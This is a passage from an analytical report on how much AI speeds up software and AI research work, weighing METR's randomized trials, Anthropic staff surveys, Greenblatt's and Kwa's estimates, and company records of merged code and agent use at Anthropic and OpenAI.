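METR started a second trial in August 2025 and recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. It again randomized each task, but included smaller and newer projects and cut the pay to $50 an hour. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a long series of steps without supervision.

In February METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of 1.22x (interval 0.92x to 1.61x). The new recruits took 4% less time, an uplift of 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x). The AI Futures Project cites these uplifts as 1.2x and 1.04x. Both intervals include 1x, which would mean AI had no effect on speed.

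METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it.

Suppose that developer has one such task and four five-hour tasks on which AI saves no time. The five tasks take 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, so the true uplift is 1.8x. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial will find an uplift of 1x.

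Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Time was also harder to record accurately when developers used agents. A developer running two agents at once might finish two tasks in an hour and record an hour for each. If each task would have taken an hour without AI, the records would show no speedup, even though the developer did twice as much work in that hour.

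A reanalysis supports METR's view that the measured speed-up is biased downward. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem somewhat able to predict where AI helps, which suggests that the tasks they held back would have shown larger gains. But 12% is still small, so the results for submitted tasks give little indication of how large those gains would have been.

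A refusal to work without AI does not prove a large speed-up. After the 2025 trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, even though AI had slowed the group down. Some said working with it took less effort. The lower pay probably also discouraged some people from taking part.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models "cause material acceleration". This is plausible, but it depends on METR's measurements, its interviews, and its reasoning about which developers and tasks were missing from the data. METR's longer account calls the data very weak evidence for how much uplift had risen since early 2025. In July, Kwa wrote that developers' preference for AI had made a randomized trial of uplift impossible.

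METR has considered several ways around the problem. More people might follow the rules if experiments were shorter, more intensive and better paid. Giving developers fixed tasks would stop them from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less realistic than work they had chosen themselves. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then be less selective about tasks, but even more of them might refuse, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR also plans to use surveys, records of real work and tests of agents.

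### Trials with other developers and tools

Most other experiments have found gains. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), by Peng and colleagues, had programmers build a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types, finished in less than half the time the others needed. *Echoes of AI* (2025), by Borg, Hewett and colleagues, summarises this trial and later ones at Google and ANZ Bank. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes three larger field experiments in which companies gave some of their developers an AI assistant for their normal work.

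| Trial | Size | Work | Reported effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 95 freelance programmers | One set task | 55.8% less time |
| Google | 96 developers | One realistic set task | 21% faster |
| ANZ Bank | About 100 participants | Set programming problems | 42.3% faster |
| Microsoft, Accenture and a third company | 4,867 developers | Normal work | 26% more tasks completed |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 developers | Own projects | 19% more time |
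| METR, late 2025 | 57 developers | Own projects | 4% to 18% less time |

The large gains come from set tasks that need little knowledge of an existing project. The Google trial used a more realistic task, and its gain was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences in skill and familiarity. The company experiments covered real work, but they counted completed tasks, and that count can rise if developers using AI simply divide their work into smaller pieces. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports gains of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture, and notes that many developers did not keep to their assigned group.

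Less experienced developers gained more in the company experiments, which may help explain why METR's experts gained nothing in early 2025. But at Google, senior developers gained more than junior ones, so experience can't be the whole explanation. Familiarity with the code they were working on may matter more.

Developers sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. Participants in the Copilot trial guessed that they had gained about 35%, but the measured gain was 55.8%. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed the wider literature in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and found that positive effects were more common in studies of developers' opinions than in objective or statistically tested results. They also counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. The evidence suggests that self-reports are usually too high, but the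 gap METR found between self-reported and measured effects can't be used as a standard discount for surveys at AI companies.

Faster coding would also save less time overall if the code took longer to maintain. Borg and colleagues tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professionals. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application. Those who used AI took 30.7% less time at the median, though this comparison was not randomized. Borg and colleagues then randomly assigned the finished code to new developers, who extended it without AI. They found no significant difference in speed or quality between developers who extended code written with AI and those who extended code written without it. The experiment dates from late 2024, before agents were common, and covers only one round of changes.

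Few randomized studies include agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes the existing economic studies as limited to tools that complete code or answer questions. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception that is closer to AI research, a small randomized experiment in which people were asked to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning and social science papers from the original code. People were about twice as fast with an agent. The true gain was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit unfinished, while every session with an agent finished in time.

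This shows that a twofold uplift is possible with recent agents on work that researchers do. But reproducing a paper is a favourable case for AI, because the method already exists and the answer is known. The best agents also solve nearly all the tasks in a related benchmark without human help. Designing a new experiment and deciding whether to believe its result are different kinds of work from reproducing a paper.

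### What a task trial can't measure

A trial like METR's estimates how much time AI saves on tasks that a developer had already decided to do. Because the trial randomly selects the tasks on which developers can use AI, other differences between the two groups of tasks should average out. The trial provides much less evidence about work that developers would not have planned without AI.

Some of that work may be very valuable, but people also use AI for things they would never have bothered to do by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check. AI might make such work more than 20 times as fast without adding much to research. The speed-up on new tasks therefore overstates their benefit, though a trial limited to planned tasks misses that benefit entirely.

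Lines of code have a similar problem. Kwa reports that, for the ten developers in the 2025 trial with suitable data, completed changes contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when AI was allowed. Becker and colleagues used a different comparison and found 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither result means that the work went faster, since tasks in the trial took longer with AI.

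The 2025 trial also left out parts of a developer's job, such as reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. An experiment on individual tasks can't show what happens when a whole team speeds up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study without random assignment, reports that developers at one company that pushed them to use AI produced code faster than their colleagues could review it.

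Trials on open-source projects could understate or overstate the uplift in frontier AI research. Research code is often newer and needs less polish than a mature public project, which should make AI more useful. Staff at AI companies can also use better models before anyone else. But an unnoticed bug in an experiment can waste a lot of compute or lead researchers to the wrong conclusion, so they may have to check AI-written code as carefully as open-source developers do. No published trial has randomized AI use among researchers at a leading AI company.

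### Starting a forecast from 2x

The trials allow a rough check of Kokotajlo's inputs. Extrapolating back from his 2x for August 2026, using his five-month doubling time, gives about 1.3x in November 2025, during METR's second trial, and 1.1x in spring 2025. The 1.3x figure is within the interval for the returning developers but above the interval for the new recruits. The 1.1x figure is above the interval from the first trial. His formula cannot produce a slowdown, because AI's contribution in it is always positive.

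This is some evidence against the 2x figure, but selection effects and the differences between open-source projects and AI companies could explain the gap. The AI Futures Project's floor of about 1.04x is a reasonable judgment about the direction of the bias, though it isn't a statistical lower bound, because METR's intervals extend below 1x.

Withheld tasks alone probably would not raise METR's estimates to 2x. If developers gained 1.04x on the tasks they submitted, withheld tasks would have to make up at least 48% of their work, measured in hours without AI, even if AI completed those tasks instantly. If they gained 1.22x, the minimum would be 39%. METR thinks only a minority of tasks and developers were missing, so a true uplift of 2x would also require large gains among developers who refused to take part, or serious errors in the recorded times.

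The better argument for 2x is that the models have improved since the trial. If AI's contribution doubled every five months from November 2025, the returning developers' speedup would have grown from 1.22x to almost 1.8x by August 2026, without any correction for selection, and the new recruits' from 1.04x to only about 1.15x. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the Automated Coder would arrive in July 2028 using the higher figure, two months later than with his own starting value, and in July 2029 using the lower one.

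But the doubling time in this argument comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, because it can't be estimated from METR's two trials. The trials used different tools and mostly different people, and the second lost many of the developers and tasks that would have mattered most. Kokotajlo's starting value of 2x is compatible with the trials, but the evidence for it is mainly what researchers say about their own work.

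## What researchers say about their own speed-up

AI researchers' estimates of their own speed-up rose from about 1.2x in late 2024 to about 12x in October 2026. Some of that increase is surely real, because the models improved a lot. But the questions, the respondents and the averaging method also changed.

### From 1.2x to 12x

While preparing AI 2027, the forecasters sent a questionnaire to a few researchers at leading AI companies. In one optional question, they asked how much AI assistance was currently multiplying the whole company's algorithmic progress, not the respondent's own speed. Five current or former researchers answered it between November 2024 and March 2025. Their estimates were roughly 1.1x, 1.15x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 2x, with a median of 1.2x.

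Lifland thought that even 1.2x was too high, and AI 2027's website gave 1.05x for December 2024. He believed that researchers tend to underestimate how much smaller a speed-up in progress is than the labour speed-up behind it, since progress also needs compute and data. Judging by their other answers, at least two of the five respondents had not understood the difference between the two. If a respondent meant that coding was 1.2x as fast, the assumptions in the first section's example give a labour uplift of 1.09x and a progress multiplier of 1.04x.

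The forecasters reached their 1.05x differently. As far as Lifland could remember, it was mostly a separate guess with a slightly different baseline year, which they checked against the survey. One reader worried that cutting a 20% gain to 5% could hide a real signal. The concern is reasonable, because some respondents may have already allowed for compute, and the cut would then correct their answers twice.

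Anthropic has surveyed its own staff repeatedly, usually about their individual productivity. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, 132 of its engineers reported a 50% gain in late 2025. In November, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 gave estimates with a median of 2x and a mean above 3x. For the next two models, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a median of 2x and a mean of 2.5x with Opus 4.6, and a geometric mean of 4x with Claude Mythos Preview.

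The Indian Express describes the 12x figure from October 2026 as an average among users of the most capable internal model, and as double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, but Infobae describes it as the upper end of the answers. Both say the figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack.

| Date | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
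| November 2024 to March 2025 | 5 current or former researchers at leading companies | Company's software progress | Median 1.2x |
| Late 2025 | 132 Anthropic engineers | Own productivity | 1.5x |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users at Anthropic | Own productivity with Opus 4.5 | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff | Own productivity with Opus 4.6 | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
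| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers, mostly outside AI companies | Value of own work; speed | Medians 1.4x to 2x; 3x |
| April 2026 | 130 Anthropic staff, by Slack poll | Productivity with Mythos Preview | Geometric mean 4x |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic staff | Own productivity with Mythos 5 | About 6x |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff with the most capable internal model | Own productivity | About 12x |

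### What 4x could mean

The Mythos Preview figure drew the most detailed criticism, from Ryan Greenblatt. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he complains that Anthropic published a potentially alarming number without saying how the question was worded or how long people spent answering it. Anthropic wrote that it took the result seriously and that the result matched internal experience, but did not say whether it believed the 4x figure.

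Greenblatt distinguishes several things that such a number could measure. He finds it most useful to measure how much faster staff would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. If they would have to do four hours of work in every hour, AI speeds up labour by 4x. The report calls this labour uplift.

A respondent might instead imagine a company with four times as many employees. That is worth much less than making the existing ones four times as fast, because people working in parallel have to coordinate and some of their work overlaps. Or the respondent might estimate how long last week's tasks would have taken without AI. Someone else might start from the share of the work that AI does, which can overstate the speed-up. If AI writes 90% of the code, people may be less than 10x as productive because they spend much of the time saved explaining the task to the AI and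 checking what it wrote.

The question about last week's tasks is probably the easiest for most people to answer, and it can produce very high numbers. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guesses that AI helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic only as much as working 1.6x as fast would have, but that they might truthfully answer this question with anything from 3x to 20x.

### Speed against value

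Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about speed and value separately. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. For speed, they estimated how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. For value, they answered three questions, such as how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. The median answer was 3x for speed, but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording.

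METR had expected a gap in this direction because people take on work that AI has made quick. Suppose an academic spends 10% of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long without it, and AI gives no help with the other 90%. The whole week's work would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI. The academic can therefore report a 3.9x speed-up, even if the website hardly matters and the research has not moved any faster.

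Tasks that would not have been done without AI seem to be common at Anthropic. Moon (2026) reports in *Anthropic Employees Use Claude for 60% of Work, Report 50% Productivity Gain* that they make up 27% of the staff's AI-assisted work. To answer a question about speed, staff have to count all of this work at the full number of hours it would have taken by hand.

Records of actual work can have the same problem. METR (2026) used Claude Code transcripts to estimate how much time seven of its technical staff had saved in January 2026. The estimates ranged from about 1.5x to 13x on tasks done with the tool. The researcher who made them regarded them as a soft upper limit and thought each person's real uplift was substantially lower.

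Value is closer to what forecasters need, but it is harder to judge. Two of METR's value questions asked what would happen without AI, one in terms of the time needed and the other in terms of the fraction of value that would remain. They should have given roughly the same result, but the answers differed noticeably. METR also examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more and had too little information on another two. The last respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was mainly in quantity.

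METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group in the survey. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff corrected their answers because they knew about its 2025 trial, in which developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. The staff may also have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

The median respondent said they would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which is consistent with a large benefit. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it used an AI model to estimate the salaries and because employers, not workers, receive most of the value of faster work.

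### Who answers, and which average

People who use AI more reported larger gains in METR's survey. If they are also more likely to reply, the survey average will be too high even if no one exaggerates. Suppose a fifth of a company's researchers use AI heavily and gain 4x, while the rest gain 1.3x. The true average is about 1.8x, but if the heavy users are three times as likely to reply, the survey average will be about 2.5x.

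About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so who chose to reply could have affected its results a lot. Todd makes the same objection to Anthropic's Mythos Preview figure. The October 2026 average covers people who were using the company's most capable model, and their gains may not be typical of all staff.

A few high answers can also raise the mean considerably. The 16 answers about Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3x to 8x. Removing one answer of 8x would lower the mean from 2.5x to about 2.15x but hardly change the median. A geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n answers, is less sensitive to extremes. METR thinks it may suit these surveys if people's errors are proportional to the size of their answers. Even a perfect average of individual gains would not give the company's speed-up, which also depends on who does the work that others have to wait for.

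### Greenblatt's lower estimates

Greenblatt estimated the speed-up of engineering work from AI at 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic by the beginning of April. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he raised his engineering estimate to 1.75x and put overall labour uplift at about 1.55x. He describes these as low-confidence guesses.

His main reason for doubting 4x is the shift towards tasks that take little effort. He also thinks AI-written code is sloppier than human code and that often nobody understands it well, which makes some kinds of error more common. These problems do less harm in AI research than elsewhere, because many experiments are small and self-contained. He believes Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

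Todd reaches a similar view by looking at what the models can do. Opus 4.6 could complete 14-hour tasks about half the time, but it reached an 80% success rate only on one-hour tasks, and METR's test tasks are tidier than most research. Todd therefore expects researchers to be able to automate less than half of their work, for an uplift below 2x. In a podcast interview in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, below the median answer of 2x in the staff survey.

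These numbers are easier to compare after converting labour uplift into the overall progress rate. Redwood Research publishes Greenblatt's formula for this, which assumes that algorithms supply two-thirds of AI progress:

```
overall progress rate = 2/3 × (labour uplift)^0.55 + 1/3
```

| Labour uplift | Overall progress rate |
|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.3x |
| 4x | 1.75x |
| 5.3x | 2x |
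| 12x | 2.9x |

If Amodei meant the overall progress rate, 15–20% corresponds to a labour uplift of about 1.45x to 1.6x, close to Greenblatt's estimate. The exponent is uncertain, though. Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range a 4x labour uplift gives an overall rate of 1.3x to 2.1x.

Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity uplift of roughly 40x, about ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt's formula requires 5.3x, and he understands that the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8x. By either figure, if staff were four times as productive, Anthropic would have been much closer to a doubling than it estimated. Greenblatt wrote that he would then expect an Automated Coder in about 1.3 years instead of four.

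Evidence from later in the year suggests that Greenblatt was too cautious about 2026. According to thezvi, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. In its November investigation, METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. By Greenblatt's formula, that would take a labour uplift of about 2.8x if AI caused half of the acceleration, and 5.3x if it caused all of it. Both figures are well above his April estimate of 1.55x, though uplift could have grown a lot in six months. They are also less than half of the 12x that staff reported.

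### A staff survey as evidence on risk

The Opus 4.6 survey was more important as evidence about risk than as a measure of productivity. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so the argument relied mainly on what the 16 employees surveyed thought it could do.

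METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, concludes that the survey could not support this. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who all thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as sixteen who thought it was zero.

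Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not contact the people who had given reassuring answers. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that employees may be less willing to give a worrying answer in conversation than on a form. One of the five never answered the question directly, and according to METR's summary of the original review, Anthropic counted the missing response as negative.

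The survey's framing could also have pushed answers down. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the table with the key question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rates this as a minor issue. Still, the same 16 people may have overstated how much AI helped them and understated how close it was to replacing them.

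METR also objected to the underlying argument, because AI could make progress much faster, with many of the same risks, without replacing researchers. For example, AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the research direction. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating an important field of research.

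A similar survey for Mythos Preview gave less reassuring results. Todd reports that one of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after further discussion. METR had recommended adding a lower minimum answer (such as a chance below 1%), using neutral wording and surveying more people.

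### Does a constant bias leave the growth rate intact?

Kokotajlo uses the Anthropic surveys to estimate how fast uplift is growing, which assumes that staff exaggerate AI's contribution by the same factor each time. Todd also takes the surveys as a sign that uplift is growing rapidly, but doubts the amount of uplift they report.

A constant factor does cancel out. Here is how it and other errors in the staff answers, which rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, would change the doubling time of AI's contribution (uplift minus 1):

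| Error in the answers | True uplift at the start | True uplift seven months later | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25x | 4x | 2.0 months |
| AI's contribution exaggerated threefold both times | 1.08x | 2x | 2.0 months |
| Whole uplift overstated by a fifth both times | 1.04x | 3.33x | 1.2 months |
| AI's contribution exaggerated 1.25-fold, then fivefold | 1.2x | 1.6x | 4.4 months |

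In the third row the bias is also constant, but it applies to the whole uplift rather than only AI's part, and true growth is faster than the surveys suggest. METR's 2025 trial fits this kind of error better. Developers in the trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and multiplying AI's negative contribution by a positive factor can't make it positive.

A growing bias would have the opposite effect, and tasks that take little effort with AI are a reason to expect the bias to grow. If a better model builds the academic's website 60 times as fast as a person instead of 30, and the academic still spends 10% of the week on such projects, the reported speed-up rises from 3.9x to 6.9x, even though the research still moves no faster.

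Kokotajlo's own estimates also imply that the exaggeration grew. With 2x in August 2026 and a doubling time of five months, his formula gives about 1.2x for September 2025 and just under 1.6x for April 2026. Staff answers would then have been nearly right in September but would have exaggerated AI's contribution about fivefold in April. Greenblatt's 1.55x for April leads to almost the same conclusion. Kokotajlo can't easily keep both a constant exaggeration and his starting value of 2x for August, because if the exaggeration had stayed at September's level, uplift would already have been about 3.6x in April.

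It is less clear whether the bias kept growing after April. If labour uplift in October was between 2.8x and 5.3x, as the calculation from METR's investigation suggests, staff were exaggerating AI's contribution by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 6. That range includes April's factor, so the bias may have stopped growing.

Changes in method also affect the growth rate. Todd puts the growth in reported uplift at about 16x a year, which matches a rise from 2.5x to 4x in two months. But the 2.5x is an arithmetic mean, while the 4x is a geometric mean. The Opus 4.6 survey's median was 2x, which is probably closer to its geometric mean than 2.5x is. A rise from 2x to 4x in two months would be growth of 64x a year.

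Amodei's estimates are some evidence that the speed-up was growing fast, even if it was still small. In the February interview he said that the total speed-up had been perhaps 5% six months earlier. Going from 5% to 15–20% in six months means doubling every three to four months. Both figures were rough recollections, however, and starting from 7% instead of 5% would lengthen the doubling time to 4–5.5 months.

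The best comparison over time comes from METR's survey, because the same people answered the same question about value for two dates. Their median was 2x for March 2026 and 1.3x for March 2025, though they gave the earlier figure from memory. The gain above 1x therefore doubled about every seven months. Using that doubling time in Kokotajlo's simple formula, with his other inputs unchanged, moves the forecast for the Automated Coder from May 2028 to early 2029. Most of these respondents worked outside the leading AI companies, where staff get better models sooner, so their uplift may have grown more slowly than Anthropic's.

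The respondents expected 2.5x by March 2027. That would mean a marked slowdown in the growth of AI's contribution, which would take about 20 months to double. METR wants to survey the same people again and compare their predictions with what they then report. It also suggests asking managers, who may judge the value of their staff's work more accurately, and repeating the salary question with a real chance that participants lose their AI tools for a month.

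## Company records of code and research output

AI companies also keep records of what their staff and AI agents produce. These records are a useful check on the surveys because they don't depend on people's memory or their sense of their own speed. But they measure activity, such as lines of code, experiments and hours of agent work, and a company can increase all of these without speeding up its research much.

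### Merged code at Anthropic

The most widely discussed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a share similar to Anthropic's 80% for his company in April.

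The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to speed. If people write as much code as before and AI adds four times that amount, AI's share is 80% and total output is five times what it was. AI's share is also 80% if it writes four-fifths of the code and the total stays the same.

Redwood Research guessed that engineers might be less than 2x as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A reader objected that the quality of accepted code would then have to have fallen a long way, but it need not have, because code can work well and still do something that nobody would have asked an engineer to write.

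Anthropic also reports an eightfold rise in code merged per person per day. It presents this as the rise for a typical engineer, but Kwa notes that the figure is total output divided by the number of contributors, so a few prolific users of agents could account for much of the rise.

If each engineer merges 8x as much code as before they had agents, and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6x the earlier amount. Engineers probably don't type 60% more code while handing most of the work to Claude. Anthropic says its tracking misses some of Claude's code and that the other 20% includes automatically generated files. It calls 8x "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

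### Kwa's case for an uplift above 2x

Kwa gets his 2.8x for labour uplift by raising the increase in code output to the power of the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. This assumes that AI doesn't help with other work. If AI made that work 1.3x as fast, the result would be 3.2x.

Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time between coding and other work in whatever way produces the most research. If extra code were useless, they would stop producing it, so the amount they produce is evidence of its value.

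This is also why the result barely changes with the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Kwa worked out what an eightfold rise in code would imply at different values:

| Elasticity | Coding uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If other work limits the pace of research, people shift time away from coding, so they can produce 8x the code only by coding extremely fast. If code can replace other work, they spend most of the day coding, and a modest gain in coding speed is enough. The two effects almost cancel.

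They cancel this well only because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4). If the real increase in useful code were 2.5x, labour uplift would range from 1.7x at an elasticity of 0.5 to 1.45x at 2.

In a second version, Kwa drops the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. He assumes instead that high-stakes code gains much less than routine code, so that an 8x gain on routine code would come with a 2x gain on high-stakes code, and that neither kind can easily replace the other. If routine code took 30% to 90% of coding time before AI, labour uplift is between 2.3x and 2.7x. His central estimate is about 2.5x.

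### Where the calculation could fail

If coding took half of researchers' time, a 2x uplift requires four times as much useful code. The argument for "above 2x" therefore fails if the 8x figure overstates the increase in useful code by more than a factor of two.

AI may use more lines of code than a person would to do the same job. Kwa's central estimate, which he draws from METR's 2025 trial and calls sketchy, is that it uses 1.83x as many. Adjusting for this reduces the rise in code to 4.4x, and the version with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.8x to 2.1x. He doubts that wordiness explains much more of the rise, because AI already wrote most of the code in the last quarter of 2025, when output was 2.5x the old level, and output still rose to 5.8x and 8x in the next two quarters. He has not found the newer models to be much wordier than their predecessors.

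That is a good reason to think the recent growth isn't padding, but the new code could still do things of little value. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, commenting on a draft, suggested that AI's code might be 1.5x as wordy and that about half of the code might be worth very little. He put the real increase at around 2.5x and concluded that the argument would then fail.

The share of time that researchers used to spend coding matters just as much. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and says that a fuller analysis should vary it. The table does so, using his formula and the exponent of 0.55 that he takes from Greenblatt to convert labour uplift into a progress multiplier:

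| Rise in useful code | Labour uplift if coding took half of the time | Progress multiplier | Labour uplift if coding took a third | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8x | 2.8x | 1.8x | 2.0x | 1.5x |
| 4.4x | 2.1x | 1.5x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.2x |

The assumption that people use their time well is the hardest to check. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that it may mean assuming no code is wasted. Researchers may write more code because working with agents is fun, or because their company encourages it. Kwa expects this problem to get worse as AI improves, while the wordiness of code should stay closer to a constant factor.

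Kwa's calculation makes it hard to believe that AI was barely helping Anthropic's researchers by mid-2026, but it doesn't establish an uplift of 2x. Rush's discounts are reasonable guesses, and they give 1.6x, almost the same as Greenblatt's estimate for April. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how much time its researchers spend coding now and how much they spent before.

### From code to finished work

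More code improves a product or a model only after several further steps. According to METR's *Notes*, open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' changes that passed a benchmark's automated tests. Anthropic counts only merged code, so its figures exclude rejected changes. But the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change. If the standard for accepting code has changed, lines merged in 2026 may not be comparable to lines merged in 2024.

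Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity a great deal but increased software releases by only 30%. That figure may understate the gain, because a release can contain more than it used to.

For an AI company, the closest thing to a release is a change that makes the next model better. Much of the new code contributes little to such changes. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026, which reduced one class of errors in the company's programming interface a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic lists the fixes among work that would not have happened without AI. They were useful to customers but provide almost no evidence about the speed of research.

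### An index of the work that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as code. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

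Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company drew the tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the bottom. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic concedes the industry has no standard method for this and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

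The size of the rise, from under 1% to 26% in six months, partly reflects where the line between levels lies. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved a lot of them from AL3 to AL4 at once. The task list also dates from July, so it may include work that people took on only because Claude had made it easy.

The index doesn't measure speed either. Even if its percentages were shares of researchers' time before AI, and the 26% now took no human time, the index wouldn't determine labour uplift. Uplift would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.4x, if the AL3 work (roughly 64% of the total) went no faster than before, and 2.4x if it went twice as fast.

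### Agents and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI published records of how much its researchers use agents in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. "Researcher" here includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

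OpenAI released a second report under the same title on 18 November. The median researcher's daily use had reached about $2,400 in October, and agent time per researcher had risen 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 working days per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agent time measures research input rather than output, so eight hours spent on a failed attempt count as much as eight hours spent solving a problem.

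The number of experiments per person seems closer to a measure of research output. At OpenAI, it reached its highest level in August 2026 since tracking began in January 2025, but the company cautions that its supply of compute also grew a lot over that time.

August is also an odd month for a research record, because OpenAI was restricting work on its most capable model. After new security rules on 7 August, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the reduction. The reallocated computing power presumably went to experiments that researchers had thought less important, and a count of experiments wouldn't show that loss.

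OpenAI's records show that in the autumn, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote in the first eight months of the year.

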